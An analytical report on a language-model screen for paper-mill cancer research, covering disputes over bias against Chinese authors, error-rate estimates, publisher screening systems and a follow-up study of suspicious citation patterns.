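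The top tenth also includes journals far less selective than *Cell*. The impact factor needed to enter it was 3 in 1999 and 7 in 2021. The 11.7% is an average over all these journals, so the share in the most selective ones may be much lower.

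## The dispute over bias against Chinese authors, spring 2026

The model flagged 36% of cancer papers from Chinese institutions, compared with 3.9% of those from the rest of the world. The gap may exist because paper mills supply a much larger share of the Chinese literature, because the model partly detects the English and research topics common in Chinese cancer laboratories, or for both reasons.

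In responses to *The BMJ* in April and May 2026, critics argued that the study could not distinguish between these explanations. Most of the retracted papers used for training came from China, while most of the controls came from Nordic countries or elite journals, so the model might flag non-native English as suspect. The critics also objected that the screen left out clinical trials and that outsiders cannot test the model because it has been withheld. They also raised the base-rate problem, which applies to flagged papers from every country.

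### How few genuine Chinese papers the model trained on

Only 101 of the 2,202 controls came from Chinese institutions. All 101 were published in elite journals, and about 71 would have gone into the training set. In their article, Scancar and colleagues say that Chinese papers are "highly represented" among the cases but give no percentage. Candal-Pedreira and colleagues had found Chinese authors on 96.8% of retracted paper-mill papers in all fields. If 90% of the cases here were Chinese, the model trained on about 1,390 Chinese paper-mill papers and 71 Chinese papers presumed genuine, a ratio of roughly 20 to 1. The model would then treat a phrase that Chinese authors use often and others rarely as a sign of a paper mill, whoever wrote it.

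The model did not receive the authors' affiliations, but the text can contain clues to them. Researchers have long trained programs to guess a writer's native language from English prose. *Examining Scientific Writing Styles from the Perspective of Linguistic Complexity* (2018) describes one that reached 80% accuracy on five groups of non-native writers. The native language is harder to guess in published research because editing removes most grammatical errors. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports that subtle stylistic preferences remain, but that programs trained on language learners' essays do poorly on scientific papers. The 80% result therefore shows only that such clues exist, and they may be much weaker in an edited abstract.

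A paper's topic probably affects whether the screen flags it more than its English does, because a genuine study of one microRNA in one cancer would resemble many of the cases and hardly any of the controls.

Language and fraud are also hard to separate in principle, because a mill whose staff speak Mandarin will presumably write English much as honest Mandarin-speaking scientists do. A model could then use that style to find the mill's papers while also flagging papers by honest scientists who write the same way.

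### The authors' defence

Scancar and colleagues had anticipated the objection, so their controls included the 101 Chinese papers and 600 from Taiwan. They also point out that the two tests combined produced only 39 false positives among the 3,375 controls. They would worry about discrimination if any country were overrepresented among these 39.

Scancar and colleagues also argue from the false negatives, the paper-mill papers that the model missed. Of these, 90% had first authors in China, compared with 47% of all the papers in the two tests. A model that flagged Chinese writing indiscriminately should rarely miss paper-mill papers from China. They conclude that the pattern "does not indicate systematic over-flagging" and that concerns about Chinese writing style are "somewhat ameliorated", but they concede a residual risk that the model associates Chinese scientific writing with paper mills.

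The Taiwanese controls are a sensible but partial precaution, because the team chose the most cited papers, which probably differ in topic and polish from the average paper by a hospital doctor in mainland China. The team doesn't mention that the Nordic controls also help. Most Swedish, Finnish and Norwegian scientists write English as a second language, so the model had plenty of genuine papers by non-native writers to learn from. That makes it less likely that the model is biased against non-native English in general than that it flags particular habits of style.

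The low number of false positives is less reassuring, because probably only about 13 of the 275 internal controls were Chinese, and neither test included a sample of genuine papers from ordinary Chinese hospitals. Even if the model wrongly flagged 20% of such papers, the tests would not have shown it. For the same reason, China could hardly have been overrepresented among the false positives. Scancar and colleagues say that 39 false positives were too few to reveal general patterns.

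### Why the missed papers do not rule out bias

The argument from false negatives should compare the 90% with the Chinese share of the paper-mill papers in the test set, since only those papers can be false negatives. It instead uses 47%, the Chinese share of all 6,745 test papers, half of which were controls that the team had deliberately taken mostly from other countries.

The Chinese share of cases can be estimated from the published figures. Chinese first authors wrote 47% of the 6,745 papers, or about 3,170. If only 13 of these were controls, the other 3,157 made up 94% of the 3,370 cases. The external test may also have included some Chinese papers from the elite journals. If there were 100 Chinese controls in total, the share would be 91%. If Chinese and other cases were equally likely to be missed, 91% to 94% of the missed papers would be Chinese, and the actual figure was 90%.

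| Paper-mill papers in the two tests | Chinese first author | Other first author |
|---|---|---|
| Total, assuming 13 Chinese controls | About 3,157 | About 213 |
| Missed by the model | About 390 | About 43 |
| Share missed | 12% | 20% |

With 100 Chinese controls, the shares missed would be 13% and 14%. The model was therefore about as good at catching Chinese paper-mill papers as others, or slightly better. If Chinese style or topics raised a paper's score, one would expect a slight advantage. The estimate depends on rounded percentages and on only about 43 missed papers from outside China, so it is very weak evidence of bias, but it removes the main evidence Scancar and colleagues offer against bias.

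The same problem affects their finding that the model missed a disproportionate number of papers on certain cancers. Gastric cancer papers made up 8% of the misses and 4% of all test papers. If nearly all the gastric cancer papers were cases, they would also make up about 8% of the cases, and the model would not have missed a disproportionate number of them.

The test scores are weak evidence about bias, because a detector could score very well on these tests without recognising anything about paper mills. If between 13 and 100 of the control papers had Chinese first authors, a program that flagged every paper with a Chinese first author and no others would have classified 94% to 97% of the test papers correctly. The actual model classified 93% correctly.

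A program that flagged papers only for having Chinese authors would flag all 497,672 Chinese papers in the corpus. The model left 64% of them, almost 320,000, unflagged, so it must respond to something narrower than Chinese authorship. That could be the wording of the mills' templates, or the style and subject of routine gene research, which honest laboratories also do.

The results for other countries leave the same uncertainty. The high shares for Iran, Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Pakistan and Malaysia show that the model can't be reacting only to the English of Mandarin speakers. Mills have customers outside China, which may fully explain these shares, but a model that wrongly flagged papers for less polished English would also produce high shares in these countries.

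### What is known about classifiers and non-native English

Most of the evidence on this kind of bias comes from tests of AI-text detectors. In 2023 Liang and colleagues tested seven of them on essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) recounts that the detectors misclassified more than half of these essays as AI-generated but made almost no errors on essays by American eighth-graders.

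The two groups of essays differed in subject as well as language, so a second experiment by Liang and colleagues is more informative. They had ChatGPT rewrite the TOEFL essays with word choices closer to a native speaker's, and far fewer were misclassified. When the vocabulary of the American essays was simplified, more were misclassified. Since each essay kept its subject, the wording must have caused the changes.

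Several of these detectors rely on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) explains that they tend to classify predictable text as AI-generated, which penalises people who write with a limited vocabulary. The cancer model was trained on labelled examples and doesn't measure perplexity, so the TOEFL result doesn't necessarily apply to it. Nor is non-native writing more predictable in every language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) reports that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were, on average, less predictable than those by native speakers.

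A study of professional editing comes closer to the case of cancer papers. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 AI-text detectors on 135,389 documents by non-native writers, testing both the original of each document and a version revised by a native-speaking editor. About half the documents came from an academic editing service, and many of the rest were for university admissions.

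Documents from 2018 to 2022 almost certainly contained no ChatGPT text, so any flag on them was a false positive. The false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the detector. Three of the 13 were classifiers trained on labelled examples, like the cancer model:

| Trained classifier | Originals wrongly flagged | Edited versions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
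| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |

The absolute rates are weak evidence because the team used every detector as supplied, with the same threshold of 0.5, and a better threshold could have lowered some of the rates considerably. The changes after editing are more useful. MAGE's false-positive rate fell by more than half when an editor improved the English, and its scores fell furthest for the most heavily edited documents. RoBERTa's rate rose slightly. The quality of the English can therefore change a classifier's result for the same research, but the size and even the direction of the effect vary between classifiers, so these results can't be used to predict how the cancer model would behave.

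Other evidence suggests that developers can avoid the bias. In *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, Hao (2026) argues that the 2023 finding came from a small dataset. Two later studies that Hao co-wrote with Jiang and others used a large writing exam and found that carefully developed detectors are not necessarily biased against non-native speakers. Hao works for ETS, which runs the GRE, and so has a professional interest in detectors that work. However, *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a comparison of sixteen systems by Stowe and colleagues, in which essays by learners of English were still more likely to be labelled machine-written.

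Exams are an unusually easy setting because the developer can obtain many genuine essays on exactly the same questions. For cancer research, the equivalent would be thousands of genuine papers by Chinese hospital doctors on the genes and cancers that mills favour. The controls included no such group, so the favourable results from exams are weak evidence that the screen is unbiased against Chinese authors.

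### How much bias would change the Chinese figures

The effect of bias on the Chinese figures depends on how often the model flags genuine Chinese papers. Writing *a* for this false-positive rate, the Rogan-Gladen correction becomes:

π = (f − a) / (s − a)

Here π and *f* refer to Chinese papers only, so *f* is 0.357 (177,907 of 497,672), and *s* is still 0.87. The table gives the results for four possible rates.

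| False-positive rate among genuine Chinese papers | True share from mills | Papers wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 3,000 | 98% |
| 4% | 38% | 12,000 | 93% |
| 10% | 33% | 33,000 | 81% |
| 20% | 24% | 76,000 | 57% |

The first two rates match the external and internal tests, which included very few Chinese controls. The internal test's false positives suggested a rate of around 12% for its Taiwanese and Chinese papers, but this was a guess based on very few papers. False-positive rates of 10% or 20% for ordinary Chinese papers are therefore quite possible. If the rate were 30%, the true share would be only 10%, and about three quarters of the flags on Chinese papers would be wrong.

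All these figures depend on the model catching 87% of Chinese paper-mill papers in the wider literature. If it catches only 60% and has a false-positive rate of 10%, the true share would be 51% instead of 33%. The flagged share could therefore be too low as well as too high.

Only a very large bias could explain the whole difference between China and other countries. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of genuine papers from outside China, about 3% of all papers from those countries would be paper-mill products. For the Chinese share to be equally low, the model would have to flag about 34% of genuine Chinese papers. That is hard to believe, especially as investigators using other methods had also found many paper-mill papers from China. A false-positive rate of 10% for Chinese papers is much easier to believe, and would mean that about 33,000 genuine ones were flagged.

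Barnett has answered a more general version of this criticism. In July 2026 Adam Day, who developed the competing Papermill Alarm, said the model was known to flag some genuine papers and that it was unclear whether this had affected a follow-up study of 20 cancer journals. Barnett replied that some flagged papers might be genuine, but that this would not change the overall trends in such a large sample. China Science Daily reported the exchange (许, 2026, *论文工厂造假论文引用量是真论文的两倍，部分期刊影响因子被夸大*).

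A large sample does not correct an error that falls mainly on one group. Barnett's reply holds for the direction of the difference between countries but not for its size. With a false-positive rate of 20% in China and 1% elsewhere, the true share would still be higher in China, at 24% compared with about 3% elsewhere, but the difference would fall from 37 percentage points to about 20.

The exclusion of clinical trials matters less. It means the 36% doesn't cover all Chinese cancer research, but adding even 50,000 Chinese trials, with none of them flagged, would lower the figure only to 32%. The exclusion also can't explain why the model flags so many of the Chinese papers it did screen.

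### A study that could settle the question

Much of the necessary work requires only the list of flagged papers, which is available on request. A researcher could use it to check whether the model flagged any particular paper in the corpus.

The researcher would need a sample of perhaps 400 genuine papers from ordinary Chinese hospitals, on the topics that mills favour. Experts would have to verify each paper from its original data, without knowing which ones the model had flagged. If the model had flagged 10% of them, the margin of error would be about three percentage points, small enough to distinguish most of the rates in the table.

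To help separate the effect of topic from that of origin, researchers could also test the model on 400 genuine papers from other countries, matched to the Chinese ones by cancer type, method, year and journal rank. If the model flagged 10% of both groups, the topic or type of study would be the likely cause. If it flagged 10% of the Chinese papers and 4% of the others, something about the Chinese papers, such as their English, would be raising the scores. Samples of 400 are large enough to detect a difference of that size.

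The team could test the effect of the English directly by running the model on titles and abstracts before and after professional editing, as Park, Jeong and Kim did with AI-text detectors. The research would be the same in both versions, so a consistent fall in scores after editing would show that the model penalises unpolished English. This test requires the model, but the team could run it without releasing the code by scoring texts chosen by independent researchers.

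The team could then measure how much the bias affects the headline figures by adding several hundred verified Chinese papers to the controls, retraining the model and screening the corpus again. If the flagged share for China stayed near 36%, the original controls had biased it little. If it fell to 20%, the first model had learned to flag many papers for features that are common in genuine Chinese papers.

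Calculating the flagged share of Chinese papers for each year would be a much easier check. Chinese authors' English was presumably no more polished in 2002 than in 2022, so a model that flagged papers mainly because of their language should flag many of the early ones too. A low share in the early years would be evidence against a language bias, but not against a bias towards certain topics, because microRNA studies became common only later.

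The hardest part would be getting a fair sample of genuine papers. When Sabel and colleagues wrote to researchers who had published suspicious neurology papers, only 45% replied. Honest doctors may have changed jobs or lost their records, and those who can still produce their data may write more polished papers than the rest. A sample limited to them could make the false-positive rate look too low. The researchers should also report how many papers the model had flagged from authors who did not reply, and recalculate the rate as if all those papers were genuine.

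## How journals and publishers responded

Three journals were already running the model on new manuscripts when the study appeared in January 2026. A wrong flag can do more harm at this stage than in a survey of published papers, because the journal knows who wrote the manuscript and must decide whether to publish it.

### The three-journal pilot

The three journals belong to one major publisher. The model runs inside their online submission systems and scores cancer manuscripts before peer review. Staff then examine flagged manuscripts with other detection tools, and a person makes the final decision. According to Scancar and colleagues, the journals never reject a manuscript because of the flag alone, only after finding a serious integrity problem. The journals do not tell authors that the model flagged their work.

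Neither the *BMJ* article nor QUT's announcement names the publisher. No results seem to have appeared since, and the research team collected no data during the pilot. The published tests did not give a false-positive rate for ordinary submissions, including those from Chinese hospitals. The journals could still measure one by recording what staff find in each flagged manuscript and running the same checks on an equal number of unflagged ones.

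The team does not tell authors about flags because it believes mills would change their templates in response. If journals announced each flag, a mill could submit one study with several different abstracts and keep the wording that drew no flag, without needing a copy of the model. Other publishers also keep details of their screening confidential "so as not to inform bad actors", according to the Swiss research magazine Horizons. Withholding the publisher's name probably helps too, since mills could otherwise send their cancer manuscripts elsewhere.

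Honest authors have good reason to object to flags they aren't told about. In the internal test, the model flagged about 4% of genuine papers, so about 40 of every 1,000 genuine manuscripts would face extra checks. Most should pass after some delay. But an editor who has seen the flag may be quicker to reject a paper for an ordinary reason, such as a lack of novelty, and the author would never learn that the flag played a part. The model might also flag the author's next manuscript, since someone who studies microRNAs in gastric cancer, for example, will tend to use similar wording again. Because authors can't challenge a flag they don't know about, journals lose a chance to discover their mistakes.

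Journals could keep the score secret but tell the author about any concrete problem, such as a reused image or a gene sequence that does not match the gene named, and then ask for the original data. The pilot journals reject papers only after a serious finding, so they should always have something specific to disclose. This seems fairer than complete silence and would reveal little about which wording the model flags. Integrity staff could also withhold the flag from the editor until they have finished their checks.

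### The *BMJ* editorial

On 26 March 2026 *The BMJ* published an editorial by Cristina Candal-Pedreira and Alberto Ruano-Ravina, who had both worked on the first general count of paper-mill retractions. They welcomed the study as "timely and necessary". Adam Day, who sells a competing detector, was more doubtful in July, when he commented on the model's false positives.

Mill papers are hard to detect partly because they are scattered across journals that examine them one at a time, according to *AI for detecting paper mill papers* (The BMJ, 2026). After publication, checking depends on a fairly small number of specialised sleuths. Some journals have little incentive to admit that they have published many such papers, and in some cases editors have taken part in the fraud. Many researchers still don't know about the problem.

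A model like the one in the study helps find paper-mill products scattered across journals, because it compares every paper with retracted ones from many journals. It can't help when a journal's editors don't want to know about suspect papers, so the editorial proposes more publicity. In extracts that Pakenham-Walsh (2026) posted to the health information forum HIFA, Candal-Pedreira and Ruano-Ravina suggest displaying each journal's retraction count and rate beside its impact indicators, and clearly showing retractions and expressions of concern on researchers' online profiles, such as ORCID records.

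Publishing retraction rates creates a problem because a journal raises its own rate when it retracts bad papers. Springer Nature retracted 2,923 papers in 2024 and 1,462 in 2025, according to its page *Research Integrity*. The fall could mean that fewer bad papers remained to be found, or that the company completed fewer investigations. If readers took a low rate as a sign of quality, a journal that ignored complaints would look better than one that acted on them.

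The retraction rate also depends on what the retractions are divided by. In *Putting Integrity at the Heart of Springer Nature*, Jegadeesan (2025) divided the 2,923 retractions by the 482,000 articles the company published in 2024 to get 0.6%. But more than 60% of the retracted papers had appeared before 2023. A fairer display would group retractions by the papers' publication year and show how many other papers had unresolved complaints against them.

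### Screening tools already in use

Large publishers were screening manuscripts for signs of paper mills well before the pilot. Their systems combine many kinds of evidence because no single sign can identify a mill paper. Chemistry World reports that one commercial tool, made by Cactus Communications in Mumbai, examines 25 elements of each paper.

The main shared system is the Integrity Hub, which the publishers' trade association STM launched in May 2022. It screens submissions automatically, and staff can also request checks on particular manuscripts. Its most distinctive check looks for the same manuscript at more than one publisher, which no publisher could do alone. Kim Eggleton of IOP Publishing highlights this check in STM's account of the Hub. It is well suited to catching mills that send one paper to several journals at once, and Chemistry World reports that about half of all duplicate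 submissions come from mills. A mill can avoid this check by submitting to one journal at a time, but then has to wait longer for a sale.

Wiley's detection service compares manuscripts with known mill papers, much as the cancer model does. According to The Publication Plan's *The paper mill problem* (2024), it also checks for tortured phrases, unusual publishing behaviour by authors, false identities, misuse of generative AI, and topics outside the journal's scope. Wiley has since added Imagetwin, a program that compares figures with a database of more than 150 million academic images. According to the company's account in Research Information's *Wiley adds AI image fraud detection to Research Exchange*, Imagetwin found more than three times as many image problems as human reviewers alone in a trial at several Wiley journals.

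Springer Nature built several tools of its own, which it describes in *Harnessing technology to strengthen research integrity*. One detects nonsensical AI-generated text, and another finds citations irrelevant to the passage where they appear. A third, SnappShot, looks for duplicated or altered images of gels and blots, the pictures of protein or DNA bands common in cancer papers. Unlike the cancer model, an image checker can give an editor evidence to look at, such as the same picture used for two supposedly different experiments.

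Publishers report the results of all this screening in ways that are hard to compare.

| Screening system | Period | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| STM Integrity Hub, more than 50 publishers | Figures issued June 2026 | About 1,000 of 200,000 manuscripts a month stopped as suspected mill products |
| Springer Nature | Two years to November 2025 | More than 83,000 mill papers identified |
| Frontiers | Each year | About 40,000 manuscripts rejected by its integrity unit |
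| Wiley, more than 270 journals | Trial reported in 2024 | 10–13% of submissions flagged |

STM's (2026) figures imply that the Hub stops 0.5% of manuscripts. In January, Times Higher Education's *‘Unseen’ efforts to catch paper mill outputs bear fruit* (2026) had also reported about 1,000 stopped a month, but out of only 125,000 manuscripts, or 0.8%. The share may have fallen as more publishers joined. More likely, the 1,000 is a rounded figure that STM had not updated, because its June sheet still dates the data to September 2025.

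Springer Nature's total averages nearly 3,500 papers a month, more than three times the figure for the whole Hub, even though Springer Nature is one of its leading members. The Hub's count therefore can't include everything its members catch with their own tools. If all 83,000 papers were submissions, they made up about 1.5% of the 5.4 million manuscripts Springer Nature received in 2024 and 2025. Frontiers' 40,000 rejections are more than a quarter of its submissions, but its integrity unit presumably rejects papers for many reasons besides links to paper mills.

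None of these percentages can confirm or refute the 9.87% from the cancer screen. Most cover every field of research, and they mix flagged manuscripts with rejected ones. More importantly, they come without error rates, so nobody outside the companies can tell how many of the rejected manuscripts were genuine.

STM's *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026) draws on interviews with 18 experts at 13 organisations, most of them publishers. It acknowledges that false positives need more work, but presents them mainly as a burden on staff, who have to check every flag. It gives less attention to the harm to authors, who may lose months to a mistaken rejection.

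The interviews also show why some publishers repeat their checks just before acceptance. Some problems appear only after submission, such as a change to the author list during revision, which can mean that a mill has sold a place on it. Screening at the start spares reviewers from assessing fakes. Speakers at a meeting in Beijing recommended early screening for roughly this reason, according to *Beijing Roundtable Addresses Research Integrity's Role in Advancing Open Science*.

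The Hub's main weakness is its limited coverage. Its members are a small fraction of the world's thousands of publishers, so a manuscript that one member rejects can go to a journal outside the system. Other journals published most of the rejected manuscripts that Souren and colleagues followed up. The small publishers with the highest flagged shares in the cancer screen would be obvious candidates for membership, if they haven't already joined. Being small is not always a disadvantage, though. Alice Black of CSIRO Publishing says in *Fake papers, flawed research and AI* (Kovac, 2026) that a small publisher can have a person look at every paper.

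### Investigating papers already in print

An editor can decline a new manuscript because of doubts alone, but retracting a published paper is much harder because the journal must justify a public notice that may damage the authors' careers.

Most publishers base their procedures on guidance from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose members include 106 publishers with more than 14,500 journals. COPE issues flowcharts for different kinds of misconduct, and each publisher adapts them. At Springer Nature, a specialist team gathers the evidence and raises the concerns with the authors and, where appropriate, their institution. It may ask outside experts to examine the data or arrange a new peer review. The team then advises the journal's editor, who makes the final decision.

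COPE recommends warning readers with an editor's note or an expression of concern while an inquiry is under way. At Springer Nature, an editor's note appears only on the article's web page. An expression of concern also appears in databases such as PubMed, so researchers are more likely to see it. A flag from the cancer model could be a reason to open an inquiry, but it would be a poor reason for either warning because many flags may be wrong.

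Publishers told STM that a clear case of plagiarism may take weeks to resolve, while one with many authors, disputed facts or a university investigation can take months or years. Mass investigations are also slow. In 2021, the Taylor & Francis journal *Bioengineered* began looking into a surge of submissions and requests to change authors. In 2025, the publisher put notices on more than 1,000 articles and stopped taking new submissions to concentrate on the investigation. The journal retracted 119 papers in October 2026 (Retraction Watch, *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues*, 2026).

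Publishers also differ in how readily they retract. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) reports that the computing society ACM first retracted a paper in 2020, although its catalogue goes back to at least 1997. ACM calls its threshold for retraction "extremely high". It publishes little cancer research, but its record shows that a lack of retractions can reflect a publisher's policy as much as the quality of its papers.

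The cancer screen flagged about 40,000 papers from Springer Nature alone. If 62% of them came from mills, as the internal test's error rates imply, the company would have about 25,000 to retract. It retracted 1,462 papers in 2025, for all reasons and in all fields, and at that pace the 25,000 would take about 17 years. Publishers can retract papers much faster in batches, as Wiley did with the Hindawi journals, but only if they find evidence common to many papers, such as manipulated peer review.

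Investigators could sensibly start with the 630 flagged papers in which earlier studies had already found wrong gene sequences or unverifiable cell lines, because they would have a specific error to raise with each paper's authors. It is unclear how many publishers have asked Barnett for the list of flagged papers. BMC, which belongs to Springer Nature, has reviewed two of its journals. Springer Nature's integrity page includes figures for 2025 but does not mention the screen.

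Neither Springer Nature's totals nor Retraction Watch's report on *Bioengineered* shows how many of the papers flagged in January have since been retracted. Anyone with the list could find out by matching it against the Retraction Watch database. Because investigations take so long, a low count after less than a year would be little evidence about the model's accuracy, and a high count could result from inquiries that began before the study. Comparing retraction rates for flagged and unflagged papers from the same journals and years would be more informative, unless the journals had used the flags to choose which papers to investigate.

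### Reducing the demand for papers

Blocking paper-mill manuscripts does not change the promotion rules that make doctors buy them. STM concedes that training researchers alone cannot counteract these pressures, and it supports two campaigns to change how institutions judge researchers, the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment and the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment. Many publishers have a conflict of interest, since they earn more when researchers publish more.

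United2Act, an alliance against paper mills with 58 member organisations, began a two-year programme in September 2025 that includes outreach to research funders. STM says funders and policymakers are increasingly interested, but it still describes coordinated action as a future step. It is unclear whether any funder, university or Chinese authority has changed its rules in response to the cancer screen. A hospital that dropped its publication quota would probably do more to reduce demand for paper-mill products than one that punished a few buyers.

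The editorial's proposal to mark retractions on researchers' profiles could make buying a paper riskier, but a buyer may already have been promoted by the time the paper is retracted. Half the retracted mill papers that Candal-Pedreira and colleagues counted had stayed in print for more than two years. The mark would matter much more if hospitals reviewed past promotions whenever a journal retracted a paper that had counted towards one. However, STM says institutions have limited capacity to check research integrity even when they first hire or promote someone.

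Barnett expects the pressure to get worse. He told Kovac he worries most academics will use AI to produce "more rather than better" research, because they compete on how much they publish.

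## Citations of flagged papers: the follow-up study of May to October 2026

A bought paper helps its buyer's career more if other papers cite it, and paper mills reportedly sell citations as well as authorship. In a second study, Barnett and colleagues looked for signs of this trade in the citations of flagged papers. They posted the study in May 2026 on bioRxiv, a website for papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*) published it in October as *Suspected distortion of citations in high-impact cancer journals*.

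The team ran the BERT model from the first screen on 33,159 papers published from 2012 to 2023 in 20 high-impact molecular oncology journals. The model flagged 4,085 (12.3%), according to 许's report on the preprint. Scancar and colleagues had found a similar share, 11.7%, in the top tenth of cancer journals, but only for 2022, when flags were near their peak. The new figure is an average over twelve years, so flags seem to be unusually common in this field. Every journal had at least one flagged paper except *Nature Cancer*, which began publishing only in 2020.

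### More citations but fewer readers

Flagged papers received 50% to 100% more citations than the other papers within one to three years of publication, according to Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026). The gap was largest in the first years and then narrowed. Nature's newsletter item on the preprint, *Fake cancer papers get more citations*, said that suspected mill papers get double the citations of genuine ones, but that is the top of the range in *PNAS*.

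The flagged papers nevertheless had fewer readers and fewer online accesses. Rediff lists these separately, so the team probably used two measures. Online accesses are normally the number of times people open an article on the journal's website. A reader count is usually the number of people who have saved the article in a reference manager such as Mendeley, which researchers use to store papers they may want to cite. Both measures miss some readers, such as those who use a free copy on another website.

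The low readership is more suspicious than the high citation count. A paper that becomes popular normally should gain readers as well as citations, but a mill can add a reference to a manuscript without anyone opening the cited paper.

The result may not apply to mill papers in less prominent journals. Half of the retracted paper-mill papers that Candal-Pedreira and colleagues counted in 2022 had 11 citations or fewer. If mills sell citations, they may save them for customers who pay for a place in a leading journal.

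### Which papers cite the flagged ones

Flagged papers mostly cited other flagged papers, and most of the citations they received also came from flagged papers. According to Barnett, this is because mills cite their own earlier products, so a dishonest researcher who buys a paper also gets a high citation count. Rene Aquarius, of the university medical centre in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, said integrity sleuths had long suspected mills of inflating citations.

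The evidence for such a deal is the citation pattern, so the title in *PNAS* calls the distortion "suspected". QUT's announcement, *Suspicious citation numbers are a red flag for research paper mill slop* (2026), similarly refers to "likely manipulation". Rediff overstates the finding when it says that the study exposed systematic manipulation by paper mills.

The flagged papers clustered in a few journals, including *Molecular Cancer* and the *Journal of Experimental & Clinical Cancer Research*. 许 reports that flagged papers accounted for 57% of these two journals' citations. The Chinese wording leaves some doubt about whether the flagged papers made or received those citations.

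### How a citing cluster raises a journal's two-year rate

A journal's impact factor for a given year is the number of citations that year to papers it published in the previous two years, divided by the number of those papers. In many countries, universities and funders consider the impact factors of the journals where a researcher has published. Barnett's team created a similar statistic, the two-year citation rate, to measure the effect of suspicious citations. From its name and purpose, it also appears to be an average number of citations per paper over two years.

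According to the preprint's estimates, flagged papers may have raised the two-year rate of the *Journal of Experimental & Clinical Cancer Research* by 10% to 21%, depending on the year. An invented example shows how a fairly small group of papers could do this.

Suppose a journal publishes 200 papers over two years, and each receives ten ordinary citations in the following year. Its rate is 2,000 / 200 = 10. Now suppose that a mill wrote 50 of the 200 papers. In the following year it places 100 new papers in various journals, and each of them cites four of the 50. That adds 400 citations:

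(2,000 + 400) / 200 = 12

The journal's citation rate rises by 20%. The mill's 50 papers now have 18 citations each, 80% more than the others. The mill used only four entries in each new paper's reference list, and none of the new papers had to appear in the journal that benefited.

More generally, if a share *q* of a journal's papers receives *r* times as many citations per paper as the rest, they raise the journal's citation rate by *q*(*r* − 1). In the example, this is 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. If flagged papers in the real journal had 1.5 to 2 times as many citations as the others, a rise of 10% to 21% would mean that the model flagged 10% to 42% of its papers.

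This formula also helps to interpret the 57%. If 57% of the journal's citations had come from flagged papers, deleting them would leave 43%, which means they had inflated the rate by 133%. The estimate of 10% to 21% must therefore count only some of those citations, or the 57% refers to citations that flagged papers received. The second reading fits the estimate reasonably well. If flagged papers had 1.5 times as many citations as the others and received 57% of the total, they would make up about 47% of the journal's papers and raise its rate by about 23%.

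The team found an early surge in citations. Early citations help a journal most, because a citation in a paper's fifth year adds nothing to the impact factor. The surge would also make the journal more attractive to the next buyer. But early citations are common in any fast-moving field, so the timing alone is weak evidence of manipulation.

A rise of this size could move a journal up the rankings but not turn an obscure journal into a leading one. *Molecular Cancer* had an impact factor of 33.9 in 2025, according to *Mapping programmable mRNA research relevant to cancer-associated immune escape*. The estimate of 10% to 21% is for the other journal, but even if extra citations had raised *Molecular Cancer*'s impact factor by 21%, it would still have been 28 without them.

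### Whether the citations support the detector

The model did not receive citation counts in training or when it scored papers. Random flags would show no link with citations, so the flagged papers must differ from the others in some real way. If anything, the training should have worked against this result, because many of the genuine examples were highly cited or came from highly cited journals.

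One possible cause of the difference, other than fraud, is the mix of journals. The flagged papers cluster in *Molecular Cancer*, where ordinary papers receive many citations. If a study pooled all 20 journals, flagged papers would seem to attract more citations partly because of where they appeared. The comparison has to be between papers from the same journal and year.

Popular topics could explain more of the pattern. The retracted papers used for training often dealt with microRNAs and long non-coding RNAs, which many laboratories have studied in recent years. A genuine paper on such a topic is more likely than most to be flagged, may attract many early citations, and will cite other papers on the same topic. If the model flagged 60% of the papers on one microRNA, an honest author who picked references at random from that literature would cite mostly flagged papers.

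National citing habits could have a similar effect, since researchers may cite colleagues in their own country more than others do. But this could explain only part of the clustering. The first screen flagged 36% of papers from Chinese institutions, so if a paper cited only Chinese papers, chosen at random, about 36% of its references would be flagged, which is well under half. The share could be higher in these 20 journals, or if the cited papers also covered a popular topic.

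*Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks* (Kojaku, Livan and Masuda, 2021) proposes an algorithm called CIDRE to find groups of journals that cite each other excessively. It compares the citations between journals with a null model, which estimates how many one would expect without manipulation. This estimate accounts for the higher rate of citation between journals in the same scientific community.

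A researcher could apply the same idea to individual papers by matching each flagged paper with an unflagged one on the same gene or type of RNA, from the same journal, year and country, and comparing their reference lists. If both groups cited flagged papers equally often, topic and nationality would explain the clustering. If the flagged group cited them much more often, Barnett's explanation would be considerably stronger.

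Popularity is a weaker explanation for the low readership, because a fashionable topic should attract both readers and citations. But the low readership could also have an innocent explanation. If Chinese researchers use Mendeley less or often read papers through other websites, papers read mostly in China would appear to have fewer readers than they do. The combination of many citations and few readers moderately supports the detector, and is better evidence than either the citation counts or the clustering alone.

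Checks of gene sequences provide some evidence that does not depend on the language model. *Verification of nucleotide sequence reagent identities in original publications* reports that the 91 papers in *Molecular Cancer* with wrong sequences had received 7,932 citations on Google Scholar, an average of 87 each. Thirty-three of them had at least 100. Papers with basic errors can therefore be very influential. But 87 citations over several years is not remarkable for a journal with an impact factor above 30, so these figures do not show that the papers were cited more than others in the journal.

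Rediff reports that the researchers consider measurable traces of citation manipulation a practical basis for future screening. Nobody has cited a new manuscript yet, but an editor can check how many flagged papers it cites. Sabel and colleagues added a similar check to their rule based on author details, but it lowered the false-alarm rate only slightly, perhaps because honest authors on the same topics also cite such papers.

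### Adam Day's objection and Barnett's reply

Day, who sells a competing detector, objected that wrongly flagged papers might have affected the results. Barnett replied that the sample was large enough for the overall trends to hold.

About 1,200 of the 4,085 flagged papers would be genuine if the model's specificity was 96%, as in its earlier internal test, or about 290 if it was 99%, as in the earlier external test. Neither test included ordinary gene studies from Chinese hospitals, so the true number of wrong flags could be higher.

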